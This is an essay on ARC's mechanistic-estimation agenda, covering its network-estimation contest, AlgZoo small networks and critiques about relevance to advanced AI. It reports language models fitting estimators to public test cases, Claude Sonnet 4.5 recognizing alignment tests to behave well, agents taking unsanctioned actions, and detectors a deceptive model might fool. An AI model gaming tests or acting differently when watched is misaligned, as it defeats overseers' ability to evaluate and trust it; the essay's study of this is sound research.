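Most of the prize money is for the best scores. ARC also awards $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, at its discretion, for the best algorithmic idea. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code.

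### Sampling wins Phase 1

As far as ARC could tell, the best entries in the warm-up round combined ARC's cumulant propagation with small trained networks that took the cumulants as input. Phase 1 then made the networks that entries had to analyze four times as deep, far deeper than those on which ARC had reported large gains. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the added depth multiplies the error by 64 for a method that tracks third-order cumulants.

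Sampling is easier on average in deeper networks, because a ReLU network's outputs for different inputs become more similar with depth. A typical neuron in the first layer has a variance of 0.68. The write-up *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* gives a variance of about 0.04 for the last layer of a Phase 1 network. Dividing that variance by 65,000 runs gives a predicted score of $6.2\times10^{-7}$ for pure sampling, and the observed score was $6.5\times10^{-7}$.

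AIcrowd reported afterwards that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Much of what is known about them comes from a survey of the write-ups by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd out of 311 himself. Several teams exploited the fact that these networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. The length of the input therefore separates from its direction:

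$$\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(X)]=\mathbb{E}\|X\|\cdot\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(U)],$$

where $U$ is a random direction. The average length is known exactly, which leaves an average over directions. Instead of choosing directions at random, these teams used a fixed set of 66,048, called a Kerdock design, which covers the sphere very evenly. One participant proved that it is within 0.023% of the best possible rule of its kind.

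Others used the network's internals to reduce the computation each run needed. They worked out which neurons are almost always active or almost always zero, and spent their computation on the rest. This takes some care, because neurons that fire once in a thousand inputs turned out to matter a lot in later layers. One team combined this with the evenly spread directions and got the most accurate published estimates of the phase. 01-1's entry also mixed the two approaches, with an exact correction to the samples at the first layer. Its score of $2.7\times10^{-7}$ was a bit more than twice as good as pure sampling. *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong* (amalgonim, 2026) reports a score of $2.1\times10^{-7}$.

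Formulas did much worse. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* learned its corrections from half a million random networks but still scored about three times worse than pure sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* began with a formula that scored worse than naive sampling, then improved its score 23-fold by switching to a better sampler. 01-1 found that adding the fourth-order cumulant to a formula reduced its error by less than half a percent.

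To see how much formulas could improve, one team replaced the approximations in the standard formula with the true values, which no real entry could use. According to jamesrahenry, this version would have placed about fifth. Two other teams found that multiplying a formula's output by roughly 0.992 cuts the error to a third, and nobody can explain why.

jamesrahenry also measured where formulas stop beating sampling as networks get deeper. At width 64 this happened before 24 layers, and at width 1,024 only at 48 layers or more. The Phase 1 shape came out almost exactly even. That looks inconsistent with the scores, but the formula's error in this comparison was about $7\times10^{-5}$, over 100 times the error of sampling with the full budget. The comparison must therefore have given sampling only a small part of that budget. Formulas can be competitive when computation is very scarce and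 then lose because, unlike sampling, they don't improve with more of it.

The public leaderboard for Phase 1 does not reliably show who won. The organizers removed two top entries whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain. The entry that then took first place used an unpublished method, and its score was still about five times better than the evenly spread directions should allow for the compute it used. The 50 public test networks were also unusually easy. When marius_binner asked about entries fitted to those networks in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, AIcrowd replied that only a re-run on new, private networks would decide the prizes.

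### Weight analysis leads in Phase 2

For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, in their words "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". It worked. The best public account is by 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, who was around tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September 2026 with an estimator that never runs the network. These are the scores around that time:

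| Method | Score | Improvement over sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling, as 504aldo estimates it | $1.2\times10^{-6}$ | |
| ARC's example, using means and covariances | $3.9\times10^{-7}$ | 3 times |
| 504aldo | $5.4\times10^{-9}$ | About 220 times |
| Leader on 10 September | $2.7\times10^{-9}$ | About 440 times |

504aldo started from ARC's method with third-order cumulants, which would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation at this size. Rewriting the formulas in an exactly equivalent form removed about 40% of the computation. Most further savings came from compressing the contributions of early layers, which lose detail as they pass through the network, and from a faster way of multiplying matrices. The final version used a quarter of the permitted computation.

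The other large gain was in accuracy. ARC's method can also track some fourth-order cumulants, but this took too much computation for 504aldo to use. 504aldo instead replaced the central part of that calculation with a multiple of the covariance, using one multiplier for each layer. This added no computation and cut the error almost in half. Why it works is an open question. Another participant tested the relationship between the replaced part and the covariance, and found that it nearly vanished in deeper layers. 504aldo replied that the two of them had measured different quantities, and corrected a labelling mistake that the other test had exposed.

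504aldo also lists 25 ideas that failed. One was to use sampling to correct the formula's remaining error. For this to help, the variance of the samples had to fall by a factor of at least 33, but the best achievable reduction was a factor of 1.5. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes another participant's early hybrid, which took 75% of its estimate from the weights and 25% from samples. It scored $3.0\times10^{-7}$ on a public set of test networks, better than either part alone but more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's score.

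Nobody has published the leaders' methods. The leaders very probably analyze the weights, since the published sampling tricks from Phase 1 improved the score only about threefold. 504aldo suspects that they represent the cumulants quite differently, but doesn't know.

The standings were still changing. After 504aldo released the code, 13 identical copies appeared under other people's names, and a participant who improved the score slightly by changing one constant ranked only around 80th. AIcrowd also planned to fix flaws in the operation counter and rescore the affected entries. It set a submission deadline of 17 October, and according to a participant's post, winners were to be announced on 15 November. No final results were found for either phase, so the 10 September leaderboard is the latest available here.

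### Methods found by language models

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to see how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score. They seem to have gotten quite far. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. jamesrahenry found similar disclosures in nearly all the late Phase 1 write-ups. The person who wrote one 82-page report never opened a code editor during the contest.

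The models also cheated, or came close to it. During the warm-up, 01-1 noticed a suspiciously sudden improvement and asked another model to check the code. GPT-5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. 01-1 then added rules against this. Later, 01-1 stopped a different model from evaluating its work on test cases it had generated.

Language models make it easy to try many ideas and record the failures. 01-1's list has 69 failures. One group of them tried to cancel part of the sampling error using quantities with known averages, but those quantities explained less than 0.5% of the variance. A model can also improve a score by means that nobody understands. ARC says it doesn't know whether it can draw general lessons from strong entries written mainly by language models.

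### What a win would be evidence for

A win for sampling is only weak evidence against the estimation claim, because a good mechanistic estimator may exist that several hundred entrants failed to find in six weeks. But the known methods did fail in Phase 1. At a fixed width of 256 and a depth of 32 layers, no sampling-free entry with a published score matched even pure sampling, let alone the better samplers. If this remains true after much more effort, it will be hard to believe that the claim holds for deep networks in any useful sense.

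If a hybrid wins, the weights must contain information that makes sampling more efficient. This would be useful, but a hybrid still relies on its samples for whatever the formula misses, so it is not mechanistic in the sense ARC wants.

A score also can't show that a method is mechanistic. The evenly spread directions beat random sampling, yet they only involve running the network on well-chosen inputs. ARC had no definition of "mechanistic" and had hoped to get around this by looking for estimators that strictly outperform sampling. The squared error of sampling after $N$ runs is proportional to $1/N$, so its sum over all $N$ is infinite. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this sum is finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample,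 after about a person-year of work on the problem. They think this only slightly weakens the case for the matching sampling principle, but note that methods like the evenly spread directions often pass the proposed test without being mechanistic.

A win by a sampling-free method in Phase 2 would be the strongest result for ARC, since outsiders would have confirmed and improved its approach under a budget that its own algorithm couldn't meet. But the organizers chose the new network shape to help such methods. If accuracy depends mainly on depth divided by width, a network with 16 layers and width 1,024 is as easy as one with 4 layers and width 256, where ARC already beat sampling by 10 to 100 times. The win would then show that much better algorithms exist, but it wouldn't extend the evidence for the estimation claim to networks that are deeper relative to their width.

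504aldo also used 16 fitted constants, one for each layer, estimated from eight public networks. These constants describe what random networks of this shape have in common, so they may be useless for trained networks or networks of another shape. ARC avoided trained networks in the contest because entrants could have used enormous amounts of computation beforehand to fit a predictor to many examples, and mechanistic methods would have struggled to compete.

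## Explaining tiny trained networks

The contest left out trained networks, which the explanation claim is about. The nearest thing to a test of that claim is ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that Hilton published in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or adjustable weights. ARC's researchers and collaborators believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but they failed to understand one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

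### The second-largest number

AlgZoo has four families of networks, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position. The numbers in each sequence are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Each of these recurrent networks reads one number at a time, with the same weights at every step. Its memory is a list $h$ of $d$ values, one for each hidden neuron, which all start at zero. When it reads the number $x_t$, it updates them by

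$$h_{t+1}=\text{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big).$$

After the last of the $n$ numbers, it calculates a score for each position, $\text{logits}=W^{oh}h_n$, and answers with the highest-scoring position. The three weight matrices contain $d+d^2+nd$ parameters in total. ARC studied three sizes in detail:

| Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% |
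| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Scoring an explanation

Researchers often disagree about when they have explained a network. ARC treats an explanation of why a trained network performs well as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. The estimate can be very crude. For example, before any analysis, one might guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. This guess is mechanistic because it uses no samples, but it is 85 percentage points too low for the 432-parameter network.

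ARC mainly judges an estimate by comparing its squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on networks this small. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 3 million and typically estimate the network's accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough random noise added to its weights to change the accuracy significantly.

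The other measure, surprise accounting, is stricter. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it by

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both parts are measured in bits, and an event with probability $p$ counts as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The surprise of an explanation is the number of times something in it happened to work out by chance. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the network's behavior would still seem to someone who knew the explanation.

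ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations. With no explanation, each of the 256 results could equally well have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Now suppose someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and the total falls to

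$$1+256\log_2\tfrac{4}{3}\approx107.25.$$

The OR gate combines two halves of the circuit, which receive the same inputs. The NOT gates in one half follow a pattern set by those in the other. Pointing this out takes 15 more bits but makes the behavior only slightly less surprising, and the total barely changes, to 107.17 bits. Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other. Together, the two patterns imply that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so the final OR must output TRUE. The total is then 23 bits, all from checking the patterns. Noticing the OR gate removes about 149 bits, and adding the AND/OR pattern to the NOT pattern removes about 84, though the NOT pattern alone barely changes the total.

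ARC uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. An explanation is complete if its total surprise, in bits, is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for instance, is 10 bits of optimization. Nobody knows the exact figure for ordinary training, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

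The count also depends on what the alternatives were. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that the only other option was an AND gate. If any of the 16 possible two-input gates could have been there, the same observation would count as 4 bits. ARC has no principled way to choose the alternatives, so whether a network counts as fully understood is partly a matter of judgment.

### Ten parameters in full

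The smallest network reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to pick the smaller one. Call its two neurons $A$ and $B$. ARC first rescales them so that the weights on the input are exactly $+1$ and $-1$, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The weights then have the form

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},$$

where $p$ and $s$ are between 0 and 1, and $q$ and $r$ are at least 1. The signs of the output weights imply that the score for $x_1$ minus the score for $x_0$ is

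$$\Delta=vB-uA$$

for some positive $u$ and $v$. The network is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_1$ is smaller and negative when $x_0$ is smaller.

If $x_0$ is positive, the first step sets $A$ to $x_0$ and $B$ to zero. The next step gives

$$A=\text{ReLU}(x_1-px_0),\qquad B=\text{ReLU}(rx_0-x_1).$$

If $x_0$ is negative, the first step instead sets $A$ to zero and $B$ to $-x_0$, and the next step gives the same formulas with $q$ in place of $p$ and $s$ in place of $r$. The plane of possible inputs therefore divides into six regions, and $\Delta$ is a linear function on each:

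| $x_0$ | Range of $x_1$ | Active neurons | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below $px_0$ | $B$ | $vr\,x_0-v\,x_1$ |
| Positive | From $px_0$ to $rx_0$ | Both | $(up+vr)\,x_0-(u+v)\,x_1$ |
| Positive | Above $rx_0$ | $A$ | $up\,x_0-u\,x_1$ |
| Negative | Below $qx_0$ | $B$ | $vs\,x_0-v\,x_1$ |
| Negative | From $qx_0$ to $sx_0$ | Both | $(uq+vs)\,x_0-(u+v)\,x_1$ |
| Negative | Above $sx_0$ | $A$ | $uq\,x_0-u\,x_1$ |

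Where only $B$ is active, $\Delta$ is positive and $x_1$ is always the smaller number. Where only $A$ is active, $\Delta$ is negative and $x_0$ is always the smaller. The network therefore makes no mistakes in these four regions.

All its mistakes occur where both neurons are active. These two regions contain the line $x_0=x_1$, and the network gets every input in them right only if the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ are equal. In the trained network they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. Its answer therefore changes along a line that is tilted away from $x_0=x_1$ by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The two regions each contain one such sliver of wrong answers, and together the slivers cover an angle of about 1/2,048. The inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is about

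$$\frac{1/2{,}048}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Finding one mistake by sampling would take 13,000 runs on average, and measuring the rate to within 10% would take over a million. Calculating the rate from the weights takes a handful of operations.

ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten weights;
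- 4 bits for whether each entry of $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each region with one active neuron;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains once the explanation is given. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, because making those coefficients nearly equal probably required optimization during training. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

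The tally seems to count four bits twice. In the first region, for example, $vr$ is larger than $v$ exactly when $r$ is larger than 1, which ARC had already checked. The same is true of the other three regions with one active neuron, so 36 bits would be enough. The verdict doesn't change, but the total can depend on how someone organizes the argument.

The analysis also shows how to improve the network. If $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ all equal 1 and the output weights all have absolute value 1, $\Delta$ is always $2(x_0-x_1)$, and the network never makes a mistake.

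### Too many regions to check

ARC describes this analysis as pretty brute-force, because it checks the regions one at a time, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. After the first number there are two regions, one for each sign. As the next number rises, each neuron switches on or off at most once, so for any given earlier numbers, two neurons can be in up to three on-off combinations. This gives the $2\times3=6$ regions of the smallest network.

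With 16 neurons there can be 17 combinations at each step. If every new number multiplied the regions by 17, a sequence of ten would have

$$2\times17^9\approx2.4\times10^{11}$$

regions. One check for each would add 240 billion bits of surprise, whereas 432 weights stored at 32 bits each take up fewer than 14,000 bits. Such an explanation would be vastly longer than the thing it explains. It would also take far more computation than sampling, which needs only a few thousand runs for a good estimate.

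The 32-parameter network is already deep enough that ARC would not consider a purely brute-force explanation adequate. By the same reckoning, it could have about $2\times5\times5=50$ regions. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the work, and produced two estimates of its accuracy that relied on different symmetries and took different amounts of computation. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, though it is less sure. The researchers again used what they had learned to build a better network by hand, which was 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the original.

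### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, ARC instead looked for features, which are meaningful quantities that the neurons represent. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that keeps track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a number $x$, they change roughly as follows:

$$N_2\leftarrow N_2+N_4,\qquad N_4\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(x-N_2-N_4).$$

Suppose the sequence begins 0.5, 1.2, 0.3. After the first number, $N_2$ is 0 and $N_4$ is 0.5. After the second, $N_2$ is 0.5 and $N_4$ is 0.7, the amount by which 1.2 exceeds the old maximum. After the third, $N_2$ is 1.2 and $N_4$ is 0, because 0.3 is not a new maximum. $N_2$ and $N_4$ always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative.

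Neuron 7 compares this maximum with the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do something similar, but each leaves out one recent number when finding the maximum. Such leave-one-out maximums are useful for this task because the maximum only drops when the largest number is left out, and it drops to the second-largest. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 1.2, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2.

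ARC hand-built a network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and finds the second-largest number with 99% accuracy. But it has 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has 16, so the trained network cannot be a copy of it. ARC could not match 11 of the 16 trained neurons to neurons in its own version. Most of those 11 have many strong connections, which makes them hard to separate into small circuits.

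The descriptions of the five neurons are also only approximate, and the errors become more significant for the more complicated neurons. Someone who assumed that the network carried out a sensible algorithm perfectly would predict that it is nearly always right, but it is wrong 4.7% of the time. Predicting that figure requires knowing how the imperfections combine. ARC did not work this out, and it concluded that its explanation was incomplete because it had not led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

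ARC publicly challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, as closely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It would consider success a major research breakthrough.

### Outside attempts

Two readers took up the network in the forum discussion of *AlgZoo*. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula predicted their behavior well:

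$$a_n(\delta)\,M_t+b_n(\delta)\max(S_t,0).$$

Here $M_t$ and $S_t$ are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and $\delta$ is how long ago the largest occurred. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance, but closer to 95% in some cases. This reader called it far from a complete explanation. It did not cover most of the other neurons or show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, and only part of it followed from the weights.

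The other reader, Keane, got further. When he set every number in a sequence except the largest two to zero, the network answered correctly every time, but disabling almost any part of the network made it much less accurate. He found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads more numbers, so its angle indicates how long ago a number arrived. The output weights convert this angle into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state helps the network determine whether the largest or second-largest number comes first.

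Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, noting that this would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large number arrives. Once this pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the later steps combine into a single linear calculation. Keane derived one such calculation for each pair of positions and found that two or three directions in the hidden state account for most of the differences in the scores.

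This is impressive work, but Keane was not sure that he had followed the brief, and he did not estimate the network's accuracy. His formula is also not enough to produce that estimate, which is what ARC wants. It contains only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero, so the mistakes must come from those eight. Taken alone, the formula would suggest an accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Sampling typically gets closer than that after about 20 runs.

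Nobody appears to have published a solution to the challenge by October 2026.

### Proofs instead of estimates

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then formally proved lower bounds on its accuracy. ARC supported the work and drew lessons from it for its own approach.

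The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. If the network had to compare four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there would be $64^4$ inputs, or about 17 million. A trivial proof takes one line but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Other proofs fall between these extremes by using some understanding of how the network works. A proof that scaled with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$ would need only about 260,000 steps. More understanding allowed a shorter proof of the same bound, or a better bound from a proof of the same length. Gross and his co-authors also found a way to measure an explanation, with the length of the proof and the looseness of the bound corresponding to the two kinds of surprise.

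The main obstacle was that shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interfere with one another, including ways unrelated to how the network performs its task. Suppose a hundred small effects each change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. Without more information about them, a proof has to allow for all of them acting in the same direction and changing the score by 1. If they are independent, the total change will usually be 0.1 or less. ARC thinks this problem makes provable guarantees unworkable for large neural networks.

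Gabriel Wu tried ARC's alternative on the same transformer. His draft roughly follows one of the proofs in the paper, but it estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. This is some evidence that the presumption of independence is useful on a trained network as well as a random one. But a proven bound has to lie below the true accuracy, often far below, so it is much easier to beat than sampling. Attempts to beat sampling on the 432-parameter network have so far failed.

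### A missing method or a false claim

Most obviously, ARC lacks a method. Checking regions gives an accurate number but only works on the smallest networks, and looking for features works on part of a larger network but doesn't give a number. ARC expects to have to combine the two and automate most of the analysis. The failed attempt also didn't test ARC's full plan, in which an algorithm builds the explanation as the network trains. Instead, people studied the finished weights by hand, which ARC regards mainly as a warm-up.

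The network might also be unusually hard to explain. It has fewer neurons than ARC needed for its handmade version, so training may have made each neuron serve several purposes. Keane's finding that nearly every part matters is consistent with this. But ARC would consider it a breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, so the peculiarities of one network cannot fully explain the difficulty.

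The failure is weak evidence against the explanation claim, since a short explanation may exist that nobody has found. It is more relevant to the finding claim. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He hopes that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Training finds much more complicated behavior by gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps. Gradient descent might also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search.

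AlgZoo does not fit this hope well so far. Training a 432-parameter network takes little compute, yet several capable people have tried and failed to explain one. Christiano could fairly reply that this compares gradient descent with work by hand. But the record of mathematics is also less encouraging than it looks, because mathematicians mostly study patterns simple enough for a person to notice and state, and training does not select for such patterns.

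People close to ARC have disagreed about what the missing method needs. Matolcsi argued, in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of his 2025 series, that explaining anything interesting requires solving capacity allocation, the problem of deciding which parts of a network to cover in an explanation of limited size. He thought this problem was extremely hard. According to a reply about a year later, ARC's plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to require solving it. ARC now imagines a series of estimators with increasing budgets, which need an explanation only for the structure in a trained network, not for a random quantity. This may well avoid the problem, but ARC has not yet shown that it does by explaining one of the larger AlgZoo networks.

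Christiano describes the agenda as a falsifiable bet. He wrote in 2026 that if it fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. AlgZoo would be a good place to test the agenda. It contains the network that ARC studied and five others of the same shape, trained from different random seeds, and ARC says a good method should also work on those five. An explanation that depended on one network's peculiarities would fail on the others.

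## Whether results on small networks say anything about advanced AI

ARC hopes eventually to explain networks with a trillion parameters, about two billion times as many as the 432-parameter network it failed to explain. Some critics think small networks are too unlike the models people use. Others think small networks leave out whatever would make an advanced AI dangerous. David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become skeptical of its agenda, and he doubts that its experiments will ever connect with its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he compares the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another lays the road in New York.

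### The case for working on real models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal workings of neural networks, and some hope to reverse-engineer them completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team has turned away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then looks for a task on existing models that measures progress towards it. Success on the task must be enough to convince the team that it has come closer to the goal.

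The team learned this partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into simpler parts that people can hopefully interpret. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how accurately the parts added up to the original activations. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell how low the error had to be or what a lower error would let them do. They learned far more from trying the tools on particular tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from these parts would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not.

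ARC has a clear standard for an estimator, which is that it should have a lower error than sampling for the same computation. But ARC's networks are open to an objection in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which warns that toy models, and even tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, are so different from current models that researchers may end up studying quirks. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, three times as many as the largest model Wu and Hilton used. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that there can be great projects on such models, but calls for a more convincing account of how they lead to the goal.

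In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger called Yogesh objects that a field cannot measure progress by both understanding and performance, because performance crowds out understanding. The essay's example is tools that describe a model's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving performance.

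One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that curiosity drives most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter counts Christiano among the few who tried to make fundamental progress in understanding intelligence, and says Yudkowsky and others no longer think such progress is plausible. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

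ARC partly agrees with both sides. It wants to understand networks completely, but it also wants a score, and Christiano expects to find out fairly soon if the agenda is failing. ARC therefore disagrees with the DeepMind team mainly about which networks to study. A team that wants results within two to five years has good reason to prefer current models. That reason counts much less against ARC if no method that works on current models would also work on a deceptive model.

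### Failures that ordinary testing finds

Low-probability estimation is meant for behavior that is too rare to show up in tests, but dangerous behavior in current AI agents is often common enough to show up. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, 50 runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one such action. Developers who cannot yet stop failures this common have little immediate use for estimates of failures that occur once in a billion runs.

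Developers may need such estimates later, because they train against the failures they find, so the remaining ones will tend to be rarer or harder to trigger. A failure can also be common across whole runs but rare in individual actions. If each run consisted of 1,000 independent actions, a failure rate of 8% per run would mean about one failure in 12,000 actions. To reduce failures to one run in a million, developers would have to reduce them to about one action in a billion.

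Tests can miss even a common failure. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector associated with recognizing tests and found misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. This kind of correction can have side effects, and the DeepMind team considers ruling them out a core difficulty.

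The example supports Hilton's argument that failures which look rare in testing can become much more likely when the inputs change. But the researchers exposed these failures with a very simple method, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. ARC would need to find hidden failures that such simple methods miss.

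### Models that could notice a test

A network with 432 parameters cannot recognize a test or plan to deceive anyone, so critics can argue that even a perfect explanation of it would reveal little about a model that can do both.

ARC's best answer is that a mechanistic estimator works from a model's weights without having to run it, so there is no test for the model to detect. This would be a big advantage over behavioral testing if the estimator remained accurate on a deceptive model.

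It is less clear whether results on small networks would apply to advanced AI. In his 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer explains that analyzing a model one neuron at a time is not enough to show it is safe, because deception would arise from how neurons interact, even though no single neuron can be deceptive. ARC therefore wants to break a model into simple parts that cannot coordinate with one another. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that it has no reason to think are correlated.

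In a deceptive model, training might have organized exactly the interactions that the estimator leaves out. This concern is realistic because cumulant propagation can fail even when training adjusts only one layer. Results on random networks therefore cannot answer it. AlgZoo's trained networks are more relevant, even though none of them is deceptive, because an estimator must handle weights that training has organized.

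Critics should also say which step of ARC's method would break on a more capable model. The general worry that advanced AI will be very different applies to nearly all empirical safety research, as the DeepMind team notes about its own work.

### A detector that a smarter model can fool

Even a perfect estimator could only measure how often a developer's catastrophe detector would report a catastrophe. Someone still has to decide what the detector should detect. Winer does not expect a short list of mathematical rules to capture morality. He would rather have an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. But such an AI might influence the user's judgment instead of improving the world. Winer says that distinguishing between the two is a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle.

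While Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers often assumed they had a reliable detector that was too slow to run on every output. For instance, developers might trust a weaker model $T$ but not a stronger model $U$. Given enough time to reason about each of $U$'s actions, $T$ may be able to judge them correctly. ARC planned to solve this easier version of the problem first and then drop the assumption. Matolcsi points out that $T$ must also remain trustworthy while many copies of it debate one another for a very long time.

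*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a special case called safe distillation. Developers train $U$ to give the same answers as $T$, but much faster. They then need a method that takes no longer than $U$ and detects when $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would give. This difference gives a clear definition of an anomaly. Such a method also seems possible in principle, because $U$ learned to solve the same problems and may contain whatever is needed to predict $T$'s answer.

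Matolcsi thinks finding this information is clearly infeasible in the worst case. Suppose $T$ chooses chess moves by searching every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, and $U$ is a fast neural network that often chooses the same moves. He cannot imagine matching $U$'s activations to parts of the search. ARC thinks it will definitely have to solve safe distillation, but none of its testbeds includes this problem. It could build such a testbed from a game as small as tic-tac-toe, where a computer can search every continuation and so detect when a network has deliberately chosen a bad move.

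If the detector is not reliable, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) falls back on anomaly detection. Neyman adds in a 2025 ARC post that the detector should be so robust that a model can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. Only deliberate attempts would then remain to be caught. This division of labor is sensible, but ARC has mostly set the anomaly claim aside.

ARC has itself looked for cases where anomaly detection might be impossible. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random integer $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

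$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n.$$

Every prime passes the test for every value of $a$, and so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is $3\times11\times17$ and passes for a different reason than primes do. Mathematicians have better tests that distinguish Carmichael numbers from primes, but ARC needs a general method for finding such differences inside a model.

Redwood's measurement tampering benchmark and EleutherAI's quirky models are the only testbeds relevant to this obstacle. Detectors tested on them had mixed success, and no model in either was trying to evade detection.

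### Inputs known only from examples

Matolcsi worries most about empirical regularities, which are facts a model has picked up from its data. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of recent American history, and no analysis of the network will uncover that reason. ARC therefore has to take some facts of this kind as given when it explains a model's behavior. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, it has gained nothing.

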